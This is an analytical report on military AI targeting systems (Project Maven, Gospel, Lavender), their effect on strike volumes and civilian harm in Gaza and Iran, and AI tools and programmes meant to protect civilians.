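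The report gives no times or error rates, so it's unclear what "performance" covers. According to War on the Rocks, the older comparison that put Maven's accuracy at 60 percent, well below that of human analysts, came from the same corps. The 20 people could correct the software's labels, so their final targets may have been more accurate than its labels. Still, the exercises are good evidence that each person can produce far more targets, but not that those targets are as sound.

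### Maven's capacity and the strikes on Iran

Language models reportedly raised Project Maven's capacity again, from around 1,000 targets processed a day to 5,000. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) attributes these figures to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project. CSIS cites an anonymous official in her book who credited language models with a fivefold gain in speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The official's fivefold gain and Manson's figures may well be the same estimate, and it is unclear what counts as processing a target.

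At 5,000 targets a day, a new one would arrive every 17 seconds, day and night. Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target.

American forces struck far fewer targets than that in Iran. The count for the first day comes from Manson. The count for the first 96 hours comes from a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic. The later counts come from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) and two earlier editions, *The First 13 Days* and *The First 29 Days*.

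| Period from the start of the war | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| First 4 days | 2,000 | about 500 |
| First 13 days | about 6,000 | about 460 |
| First 29 days | more than 11,000 | about 380 |
| First 38 days | more than 13,000 | about 340 |

The 13,000 are often called strikes, but Central Command counts targets, and one target may take several bombs.

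Even the first day used only a fifth of the claimed capacity, and the average day used about 7 percent. The supply of aircraft and munitions probably limited the strikes. Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces flew around 10,000 missions, which works out to 1.3 targets per mission. At that ratio, striking 5,000 targets a day would take about 3,800 missions a day, and the campaign averaged about 260. This estimate is rough because some targets were hit by missiles fired from ships and from the ground, but those missiles could not account for so large a difference.

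So by the later weeks, at least, a shortage of targets probably wasn't limiting the campaign. That gives some support to the case for military AI, because a commander with 5,000 candidate targets and bombs for 340 can reject every doubtful one. There is no public information on whether anyone in Central Command used the surplus this way.

The first day's total is also a poor measure of how fast software finds targets, because staff had prepared the list beforehand. Israel also prepared targets in advance for its part of the war. Ynetnews' *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* describes a military intelligence department that added staff and increased its number of possible targets by hundreds of percent after the 12-day war of 2025. Some of the growth that people credit to software must come from the extra staff.

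Comparisons with earlier wars appear to conflict. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Cooper called the opening of the Iran campaign nearly "double the scale" of the one in Iraq in 2003. If a force without Maven could manage about half as much in 2003, the limit then was well above 100 targets a day. Both statements could be true if CSIS means the number of targets a team of a given size can handle and Cooper meant the size of the bombardment. In that case the software mainly saved labour and weeks of preparation, and a government willing to pay for 2,000 staff could have launched a large opening attack without it.

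Faster software is more likely to have raised the number of strikes on targets that appeared during the fighting. Caine put these at more than 4,000 of the 13,000, according to LatestLY, or a little over 100 a day. A launcher that drives out of a tunnel may be gone in half an hour, so a team that needs two hours would be too late to attack it. Working faster also leaves little time to find out who else is near the launcher.

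### What Gospel and Lavender do

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) is the Israeli military's main software for producing targets. It combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted calls, satellite images, social media and other data, and gives the coordinates of suspected tunnels, rockets and other military sites. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation describes one algorithm that searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide their digging when they buried a rocket. A former officer said the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the target bank, a stored list of targets with precise locations.

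Lavender is a program for finding human targets, first described in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. Developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned which characteristics they shared, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the score above which a person became a possible target.

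Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. The sources said the military preferred to attack people at home because they were easiest to find there. A high score could therefore lead the military to bomb a house with the person's relatives inside.

The Israeli military disputes this description. The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and said analysts must check every target independently.

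The denial is hard to reconcile with a public lecture in 2023 by the Israeli officer who headed the data science centre in Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, though he stressed that people take the decisions. Three people familiar with the systems separately told The Washington Post about Lavender's scores. The word "database" may still be accurate for what many soldiers saw, because an analyst who looked up a name in Lavender might never have seen the program that scored it. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes Lavender as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses.

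### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, made the most quoted claim about Gospel. He said that Israel had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that Gospel produced 100 a day once Israel switched it on in the war of May 2021. That would be a 730-fold increase.

The number of targets that Israel struck grew much less. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* gives totals for five wars in Gaza:

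| War | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, up to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

At 50 targets a year, Israel would have needed a century to list those it struck in 2014, so Kochavi's low figure must refer to quiet years or to one kind of carefully researched target. The pace in 2023 was two to four times that of the earlier wars, a big increase but far less than 730-fold.

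The 2021 war suggests that Gospel alone does not determine the number of strikes. Israeli commanders promoted it as the first AI war, yet the daily average of strikes was lower than in 2008–09 or 2012. Forces attacked only about half of the 100 targets that the system produced each day, according to Business Insider. An officer of Unit 8200 said data science had helped to hit 450 targets in that war, or about 30 percent of the total.

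On 2 November 2023, 27 days into the next war, the Israeli military announced that it had struck more than 12,000 targets. It credited Gospel only with helping, though many readers took this to mean that Gospel had found them all. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reports that the responsible directorate began the war with several thousand targets and was adding about 150 a day. At that rate it would have added about 4,000 in 27 days, equal to a third of the number struck. The same article reports that the directorate had tripled its list, which implies a larger number of new targets, so the share is uncertain. Gospel may also have produced some of the older targets, since it had been running for more than two years.

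### Lavender's error rate and the 20-second check

About two weeks into the war, according to +972's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred people whom Lavender had picked. They found that 90 percent had links to Hamas, and the army then let officers rely on the list. At its peak, the list had 37,000 names. If one in ten was wrong, it included about 3,700 people with no links to Hamas.

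The true number could be higher, because the test measured any affiliation with Hamas. Hamas governed Gaza and employed police and rescue workers, and the law permits attacks on members of its armed wing, not on everyone with a link to it. One source said that the data used to train Lavender had included civil defence workers. Officers also changed the threshold, and a 90 percent result at one threshold doesn't carry over to a lower one. A senior officer called B. said that they lowered it on days with too few targets, and that at times the system then brought up police officers and civil defence staff.

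B. also said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to hear whether the voice on the phone was a man's. If so, this check could not have prevented a mistake that B. called common, which was targeting a militant's brother who had borrowed his phone. The claim spread around the world, though Fortune noted that the sources were unnamed and that it could not verify their account.

Later reporting describes more varied vetting. The Washington Post found that vetting a target from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm one of Lavender's predictions, and the military cut this to one when the war began. Kingsley reports that some officers accepted a person as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role, while three officers said that in other units being listed in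 Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) concludes from the Post's investigation that the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders accepted. The point about commanders is sound, because someone approved the 90 percent, lowered the threshold and halved the required evidence. But the Post also reports that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming Lavender's prediction, and that at certain times they had to confirm only that the target was male. The investigation therefore doesn't refute B.'s figure of 20 seconds. Most likely some units spent hours on a name and others hardly looked, but there is no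 public count of how many units did each.

### Which came first, the order or the software?

Israel's military decided to bomb on a new scale within hours of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. Kingsley describes an order issued at 1 p.m. that day, while Israeli troops were still fighting Hamas inside Israel. It let mid-ranking officers attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars the limit had often been zero and sometimes five. A second order the next evening allowed strikes to endanger a total of up to 500 civilians a day, and the military dropped that limit two days later.

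The first order raised both the number of strikes and the harm that each could cause, and neither increase required software. One family's experience shows how the rules changed. Israel had known of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, since at least 2014, when it targeted him after calling his neighbours and dropping a small warning projectile on the roof. Nobody died in that strike. On 10 October 2023 Israel gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting, and the strike killed him and 20 of his relatives.

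The early numbers fit this account. Israel struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, about 537 a day, which was faster than its average over the following weeks. Nearly half were what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. +972's sources said the army attacks these largely to pressure Hamas by shocking civilians. An analyst can find a tower block without an algorithm, and one former official said almost any building in Gaza could qualify because Hamas has some presence everywhere.

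Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force went through much of its target bank within days, and five said their superiors encouraged them to propose a certain number of new targets daily. Two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that Gospel replenished the target bank, which let the campaign continue without a break. In earlier wars, a shortage of targets had slowed the bombing. Former intelligence officers told +972 that the air force had run out of worthwhile targets after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021.

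The software was meant to remove this limit. Before Yossi Sariel took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, he wrote a book about the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and complained that no number of people could produce enough of them in a war. He wanted more targets, whereas supporters of military AI usually promise that it will give analysts more time to think.

But Gospel was already producing 100 targets a day in 2021, and the air force still ran out of them. The intensity of that war was ordinary. By 2023, Israel had changed its definition of a target. Its earlier lists of people to kill in their homes held a few dozen senior commanders, while the new policy covered every member of Hamas's armed wing, about 30,000 people by Israel's estimate. That policy would have been hard to carry out without the software because, as B. said, Israel had not routinely tracked junior members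 and didn't know who they were.

So AI helped carry out a decision that Israel's leaders had already made, and removed a shortage that would probably have slowed it. Some evidence suggests that it also led to strikes nobody at the top had asked for. One source told +972 that when attacks slowed down, he added about 1,200 new people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord", and later thought this had been a serious decision for someone at his level. With paper files, this would have taken other people months of work, and someone would have asked him to justify it.

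Even with the same software, other limits could slow the bombing. When the army cut the permitted civilian deaths for a junior militant from 15 to five, B. said, it became "really difficult" to attack, because a family at home usually exceeded the limit. The army later raised the limit again. Another officer said the mass bombing of junior members stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks and fewer than that in the next eight months, so the weekly rate fell to less than a fifth of its earlier level. The civilian-death limit and the need to save bombs don't explain the whole fall, because by then most homes in northern Gaza were damaged and their owners had fled, which made house-tracking software less useful.

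Several experts interviewed in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* blame the people who used the systems. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, agreed that the problem isn't the AI, but said it gives militaries "a rationale to be more violent". That claim is harder to test than the one about shortages, though B. gave an example of it when he said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier.

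### The same war without AI

Defenders of the software can accept nearly all of this and still argue that it saved lives. They can say that the order of 7 October would have been in force without Gospel, and that officers under pressure to attack would have relied on old lists and guesswork, or shelled whole districts. The Israeli military told The Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. B. himself trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

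This argument is good when the targets are weapons and fighters in the field. Ynetnews describes a Hamas squad that was about to fire an anti-tank missile at Israeli troops. A sensor detected the squad, and within six minutes staff had confirmed its position and a jet had attacked. A slower system would have cost soldiers' lives, and the likely alternative, shelling the general area, would have been worse for anyone living there.

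The argument is much weaker for strikes on junior militants at home. If Israel wouldn't have known who they were without Lavender, it might not have struck a given house at all. The army might instead have flattened the whole street. This is plausible because the air force's chief of staff said it had attacked entire neighbourhoods on a large scale and not surgically. But he was describing a campaign that had the software, so his statement doesn't show what Israel would have done without it.

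The software's information was also sometimes worse than what it replaced, though the argument depends on its being better. An internal audit found that one language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer, and Arabic tools misinterpreted slang. Hamas members used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the system couldn't distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. One unit estimated how many people remained in a building with a program that compared the number of phones in the district with its normal population. A soldier told the Post that calling the residents would have been slower but more accurate. Human Rights Watch (2024) adds that many people could not charge their phones because Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza.

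The army had also lost some of the human expertise it could have used instead of AI. Under Sariel, Unit 8200 cut Arabic specialists and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. By October 2023, 60 percent of its staff had engineering and technology jobs, twice the share a decade earlier. Two former commanders thought this focus was a major reason why the unit failed to act on an analyst's warning before the Hamas attack. Without Gospel in October 2023, the remaining analysts would have done badly, but a fair comparison is between an army using Gospel and one that had kept its Arabic specialists.

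Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, thinks Western armies must adopt such tools. He called them a game-changer for pace, but when asked about quality, he said, "I don't think so."

### Records that would settle the question

Investigators with access to the military's files could best test these explanations by counting the approved targets still waiting for a strike at the end of each day. If hundreds were always waiting, the supply of aircraft or bombs limited the number of strikes, and extra targets from software could not have added many. If almost none were waiting, each new target probably led to another attack.

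For every target struck, the files should also show:

- when it entered the target bank, and whether a person or a program first proposed it
- for a person, the Lavender score and the threshold in force that day
- what other evidence the analyst used, and how long the check took
- the limit on civilian deaths at the time of the strike

With these, an investigator could compare the days just before and after the limit fell from 15 to five. The software and the enemy didn't change between those days, so a sharp drop in strikes would show how much the number of strikes depended on the rule. The investigator could also compare units. If units that waited to overhear an admission made far fewer mistakes than units that accepted a listing in Lavender, weak checking caused much of the harm. If both made about the same number, the extra evidence added little.

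For Iran, the Pentagon would need to release the number of targets Maven proposed each day, the number staff rejected, and the number they approved but never attacked. A high rejection rate would be the best available sign that commanders used the surplus of targets to be more selective. Rejections should rise with proposals. If rejections stayed flat while proposals went from 1,000 to 5,000, the reviewers were not keeping up.

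Some of this evidence may never have existed. The people who wrote reports for senior Israeli commanders did not state whether a finding came from an algorithm or an analyst, and one former official doubted that they always knew. Eleven officers told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count dead civilians even when it reviewed a strike. An army that is only now buying such software can add fields for the source of each finding and the number of civilians killed to its target files before the first operation, at almost no cost.

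## Using AI to protect civilians

Gospel and Lavender look for people and places to attack. Developers can use similar techniques to build systems that look for civilians and warn a crew before it fires. This is the most direct way for AI to reduce civilian harm, because the benefit doesn't depend on a commander choosing to use the time AI saves to check targets.

Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, found no military that chose equipment for its value in protecting civilians. Armed forces bought precision weapons to hit their targets more effectively, but precision does not protect civilians whom a crew has mistaken for enemy fighters.

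### How 2,000 incidents happened

Lewis and Ilachinski wrote their study for CNA, an American research organisation that has long worked for the military. CNA began studying civilian harm through its work on friendly fire. Its analysts reconstructed incidents from the Iraq war using investigation reports, digital data from weapons systems and press accounts. In one case, a pilot linked correct information about a threat to the wrong location, and the attack hurt both civilians and friendly forces.

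The analysts applied the same method to civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. They eventually covered about 2,000 incidents and grouped them by cause:

- Misperception: soldiers take a civilian's appearance or behaviour for a threat, for example when a driver fails to slow down at a checkpoint.
- Misassociation: correct information about a target becomes attached to a civilian, as when a drone crew loses one car and follows another.
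- Unexpected presence: civilians are hidden inside a building, or arrive after staff have estimated the incidental harm.
- Unexpected effects: the weapon misses, damages the house next door or sets off a second explosion.

Misperception and misassociation are both forms of misidentification. The other two cause incidental harm. A commander may expect and accept this harm, but in most of the cases CNA reviewed, nobody had expected it. In a 2023 summary of this work, CNA counted 12 such pathways and concluded that AI could at least partly address all of them.

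Knowing what causes civilian harm can matter more than having the technology. Commanders in Afghanistan assumed that they were hitting real targets with civilians nearby, but in about half of the incidents troops had mistaken civilians for targets. CNA blames this assumption for the failure of attempts to reduce harm between 2006 and 2008. A different colour of warning laser, for example, would have helped more than an algorithm, because drivers took the green lasers that some troops used as a signal to proceed, and the troops then fired on them.

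### Four kinds of alert

To match AI to these causes, Lewis and Ilachinski listed nine protective measures and marked which of 33 kinds of AI could support each one. They relied on their own judgement and accepted that others might dispute individual entries. They thought four functions the most promising places to start:

| What the software would do | Why people miss the problem now |
|---|---|
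| Warn that a person or vehicle is entering the target area | Drone operators often zoom in just before they fire |
| Compare a new image with the one used to estimate civilian harm | No standard tool looks for changes after the estimate |
| Warn that a tracked vehicle may be a different one | Nobody re-examines the target once tracking has begun |
| Recognise a red cross, red crescent or other protected symbol | Infrared cameras don't show colours clearly |

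The study identified potential uses but did not measure results. It mentions Australian field experiments with symbol recognition and calls them useful, but gives no figures. All 2,000 incidents ended in harm, so they can't show how often an alert would have sounded during strikes that harmed nobody.

In an invented example, a civilian walks into the target area at the last minute in 20 of 1,000 planned strikes. The software detects the civilian in 18 of those strikes and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other 980, or 98 times. Only 18 of its 116 alerts, about 16 percent, are correct.

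That record may be good enough for alerts meant to protect civilians, though it would be poor for software that finds targets. A false alarm usually causes a short delay, while a correct one can save a life. But waiting is dangerous in some cases, such as when troops are under fire. Crews who hear mostly false alarms may also learn to ignore them, so a force should test the alerts on video of old strikes, including many that went well, before relying on them.

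Lewis and Ilachinski also asked whether AI could have prevented the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The military had mistaken an aid worker driving a car for a suicide bomber. Software might have detected his family in the courtyard and paused the attack. It might also have shown that one of his stops that day was the site of a humanitarian organisation. The second idea is more convincing because it addresses the mistake about who he was. But Lewis and Ilachinski knew in hindsight which facts mattered, and an alert would have helped only if people expecting a bomb at the airport had believed it.

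### Checking a planned strike against a no-strike list

Palantir already sells one kind of protective check. Its engineers showed Air & Space Forces Magazine a "collateral concern check", which works in four steps:

1. The user sets a radius around the proposed target and chooses which data to search. The global no-strike list is always included.
2. The software looks for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites within that distance.
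3. An optional AI tool scans reports from aid workers, photographs, videos and social media for other signs of civilians. The user confirms or rejects each finding.
4. A targeting officer weighs the results and decides what to do.

The search depends on complete, current data. If nobody has listed a new clinic, or a school is still recorded as a naval base, as at Minab, the software finds no civilian site, and the result looks the same as for an empty field. Palantir's *Target Workbench*, a product sheet, describes alerts about the "decay time of intelligence", which could prompt a user to look for newer information. Aid groups could also report their own locations, and in 2023 CNA described a system that would send these reports straight into military software.

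The search radius is hard to choose. A 200-metre search will miss a school 250 metres away, which matters if the bomb is large or the target's position is uncertain. But doubling the radius quadruples the area, so in an evenly built city, a search that finds five civilian sites within 200 metres will find about 20 within 400. A hurried team has a reason to prefer the shorter list. A search of any practical radius will also fail to show that a power station supplies a hospital across town.

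Users also decide how many checks to run, and they can't know from one check on Monday who will be in the building on Thursday. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in Britain and Europe, told the BBC that the company's military customers are responsible for how they use its technology. A force that buys the tool should therefore have a senior headquarters set the minimum radius and number of checks, so that the team under pressure to strike can't lower them. The software should hold back any target that lacks a recent check and keep a record of every override.

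Even a good check for risk to civilians can lead to more strikes. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations over Afghanistan, told the magazine that getting a target approved in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days. The rules for some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. If software can provide that assurance in minutes, commanders will approve more targets. The additional strikes won't harm civilians if the assurance is sound, but an unreliable check would cause more harm than the slow process it replaced.

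### The Red Cross's doubts

Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser to the Red Cross, accepted in a 2023 analysis that AI tools could alert forces to civilians or recognise protective emblems. But they noted that new military technology often comes with promises of safer war, which do not always come true.

Their doubt is partly about trust. When several programs work in sequence, a small error in the first can distort the results of all the others, and the user may be unable to trace it. In 2003, American Patriot missile systems twice fired at friendly aircraft after classifying them as missiles. Investigators found that training had taught the operators to trust the software. Users of a tool meant to protect civilians could similarly trust it when it wrongly reports that no civilians are present.

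They also doubted that faster software gives people more time to be careful. Somebody has to watch a neighbourhood in real time to learn its "pattern of life", meaning who comes and goes and when. Old footage of Kabul would not have helped in August 2021, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed the city. After the strike, the head of Central Command said his forces had not had "the luxury of time" to study the pattern of life.

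Stewart and Hinds add that the promise of saving time oversimplifies targeting, because planners come to understand a situation by working through it, and a commander who receives a finished plan has not done that work. Waiting also gives civilians time to shelter or leave, and gives commanders other options. In 2010, the American pilot Houston Cantwell chose not to bomb buildings in an Afghan town, although fighters inside them were shooting at a convoy. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and dealt with the fighters.

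The argument about observation is convincing. Software can watch ten streets at once, but if it watches only on a Tuesday, it will miss a market held on Fridays. The argument is weaker against the alerts that CNA proposed, because software can detect a child who has just entered the target area without extra days of observation.

In a very large war, there may be no time to watch. Christopher Maier, then the Pentagon official in charge of special operations policy, said in Defense One's *Special operators hope AI can reduce civilian deaths in combat* that planners were considering thousands of strikes in an hour. He thought protecting civilians on that scale would require automation. Deptula would not use such tools in a war with China, where he expects targets such as an invasion fleet or a buried command centre. He is probably right about ships at sea, but he also spoke of cutting the lines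 of communication between Beijing and Nanjing, which would run through places where many people live.

### The Pentagon's civilian harm programme

The United States built a programme that could have used such tools. Congress required a policy on civilian casualties in 2018, and in August 2022 the Pentagon published an action plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to supply research, training and expert help to the regional commands. By the end of 2024, the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, whose author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

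Some of them mapped where civilians lived and which services they depended on. Others worked in "red teams", which challenge plans, or investigated reports of harm. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) states that Central Command brought red-team and civilian-environment analysts into its targeting for Poseidon Archer, the first of the two Yemen campaigns. Their involvement may be one more reason that campaign killed so few civilians, though nobody can separate its effect from that of the stricter rules.

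The cuts began in early 2025. The Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed to abolish the centre or shrink it drastically. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced no formal decision, but funding stopped and most of the staff left. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the programme's staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some part-time.

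The Pentagon has given several reasons. Officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the work "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". He later told generals that there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant, and policy chief Elbridge Colby wrote that it should reflect the current leadership's priorities. Redundancy would be a good reason if other staff were already doing the work, but the Joint Staff, which advises the Pentagon's leaders, disputed that they were.

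So did the commanders. Hegseth asked them whether to cut 65 percent of the staff, keep only one small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine chose the 65 percent cut, and two rejected all three options because they wanted to keep the whole programme. Central Command wrote that the programme had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal", and warned that cuts would make misidentification more likely. It wanted to keep all 16 of its programme staff and said it needed at least nine, but was left with one.

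These commanders were telling a new boss something he did not want to hear, which makes their view more credible than the usual defence of a budget, but it is still an opinion. In March 2024, federal auditors had urged the Pentagon to set goals and measure whether the action plan worked, and the Pentagon rejected the advice. A year later, when the programme had to be justified, there was little data to show its value.

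### What the Inspector General found

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published its evaluation on 13 May. In February 2025 it had judged most of the 11 objectives to be mostly complete. None was fully complete by the deadline at the end of September 2025.

The Trump administration's cuts were one of several causes. Fourteen parts of the Pentagon had struggled to hire and train qualified people. The committee in charge did not settle which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years into a plan meant to last about three. It also had no reliable way to track progress.

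In 2025, the Army stopped funding a planned database of civilian harm that the Pentagon badly needed. This was the most serious loss for anyone who wants to judge military AI. The main findings describe the system as on track for first use that October, but according to an appendix, testers had found it unusable, with serious problems in its interfaces and data handling.

The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security goes further and calls this a violation. Colby replied that the Pentagon had appointed the required official and that the center still had full-time staff. The Inspector General's office answered that the law also assigns specific tasks to both the official and the center. The office's reading is better, because the Pentagon doesn't fulfil the law if the center lacks the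 means to carry out those tasks.

Colby has since changed his position. ProPublica reports that in April 2026 he proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size, and moving the center from the Army to the Joint Staff. Congress has also considered new requirements for it.

### An AI assistant and nine people

*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (The Intercept, July 2026) described the center's annual report before the Pentagon released it. The center shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by that autumn, and it developed an AI assistant over the same financial year.

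The assistant combines the center's knowledge of civilian protection with an Army AI platform called AskSage. In a pilot during a Scarlet Dragon exercise, staff used it with Maven and cut the time to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent. Three other Army corps asked for access. The center also helped build a layer in Maven that shows civilian information to the people who plan attacks, and a defence official told The Intercept that this improved protection for civilians.

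The Department of War reports that an AI assistant sped up the checking of information about where civilians are, which is useful before a strike. The headline's phrase "AI assessments" could mislead readers into thinking that AI assessed who had died in a strike, which the department does not claim. The department also gives no error rate, so readers can't tell whether the assistant validated the information or merely approved it quickly.

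The staff cuts followed from policy and budget decisions, and there is no evidence that the Pentagon made them because it had the assistant. But a commander with one protection officer and a quick tool may well come to rely on the tool, whatever its makers intended.

In another invented example, a protection team of 40 spends a quarter of its time validating information. Software that cuts validation time by 97 percent saves about 24 percent of the team's work. If the team then shrinks to nine people, they can do the work of about 12. The software would make up for the other 31 only if validation had taken about 80 percent of the original team's time.

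The remaining work is also harder to automate:

| Job | What software can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping civilian life | Gather and compare records of homes, schools and clinics | Judge whether people still live as the records suggest |
| Challenging a target | List facts that don't fit | Argue with a commander who wants to strike |
| Investigating harm | Translate reports and match them to strikes | Question witnesses and decide what happened |
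| Learning from mistakes | Spot a rising rate of harm | Find out why and change the rules |

AI helps protection staff if it gives them more time for the jobs in the last column, but replaces them if nobody does those jobs any more. A buyer can tell which has happened by asking who receives the software's warnings, whether that person can stop a strike, and how often they have done so. Staff also need permission to investigate, which better software can't give them. Officials told The Intercept that the center's remaining staff were not allowed to investigate the worst incidents.

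### Measuring harm after strikes

The clearest measured success in CNA's study came from a spreadsheet that international forces in Afghanistan used to record civilian harm. They began it in late 2008, at first to rebut accusations, and listed the date, time, place, unit, type of operation and number of civilians harmed. Analysts then looked for patterns and noticed, for example, that forces had become more careful about bombing houses but were still striking groups of people outdoors. Commanders then clarified the rules.

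Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year. In January 2011 the analysts saw the rate rising for several types of operation and alerted headquarters, which made changes that brought it down again. CNA had helped design these measures, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Even so, this evidence is better than for any of the AI tools.

Records can also show when a policy meant to protect civilians puts them at greater risk. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots after a few harmed civilians. Analysis showed that civilian harm then rose overall, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn people before shooting at them.

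CNA's harm rate is the share of strikes that harm any civilian. A force also needs to know the harm per strike, because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that four of 100 strikes in one month harm civilians and kill eight people in total. The next month, two of 100 strikes harm civilians, but they kill 50 people. The harm rate has halved, but deaths per strike have risen more than sixfold.

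Neither figure means much unless someone investigates civilian deaths. In May 2026, Admiral Cooper told Congress that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used against Iran. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents there. When a senator asked about reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools, Cooper said Central Command had not looked into them. Five days later, he testified that he and his team had spent the weekend looking into them, and that only the Minab school matched an American strike. Israel was also bombing Iran, so some of the reports may well concern Israeli strikes. But Just Security points out that Cooper's answer contradicts other groups' findings and that the review did not follow Pentagon procedures.

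Cutting investigators can make a force look safer even when it harms more civilians. If a campaign harms civilians in 100 incidents and investigators confirm 60 percent of them, the official count is 60. If the next campaign harms civilians in 200 incidents and a much smaller team confirms 3 percent, the official count is six. The official count fell by 90 percent although the number of incidents doubled. Anyone who bought targeting software between the two campaigns could cite that drop as evidence that the software worked.

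AI suits this work because the reports are numerous and the first steps are dull. A study the center commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, recommended using AI to analyse data on civilian harm in large wars. Software could translate witnesses' posts, group those that describe the same event and compare the time and place with a log of strikes. A person would then judge the likely matches. The software would miss events reported with a wrong date or a vague location, so staff should also examine a sample of the reports it rejects. It would also find nothing where people had no internet or nobody had survived to post.

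Besides noting which AI tools the team used, a force should record for every strike:

- how many civilians it expected to harm, and how many it harmed
- whether any harm came from misidentification or was incidental
- which protective checks the team ran, what they found and whether anyone overrode them
- who looked for civilian harm afterwards, and how

Comparing expected with actual harm would also improve the estimates. Lewis and Ilachinski note that forces do not use results from real operations to correct the models they use to predict civilian harm. The force should also count the strikes it cancels after an alert, because casualty lists do not show the harm that a working tool prevents.

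Finally, investigators should examine a random sample of strikes in full, whether or not anyone has complained. Fifty would be a start, but even if none of them harmed a civilian, about 6 percent of all strikes could still have done so, or nearly 800 of the 13,000 targets struck in Iran.

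## Keeping human approval more than a formality

Most safeguards on military AI end with a person who can refuse to strike. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Cooper said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Eva-Nour Repussard quotes him in an article excerpted in Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS The Election Deniers Are in Retreat*, and answers that people can take part in a decision in name only. Whether the person's approval adds anything depends largely on how they treat the software's advice and how much time they have to check it.

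### Trusting software too much or too little

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because no alarm sounded, as perhaps happened with the school in Minab. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative.

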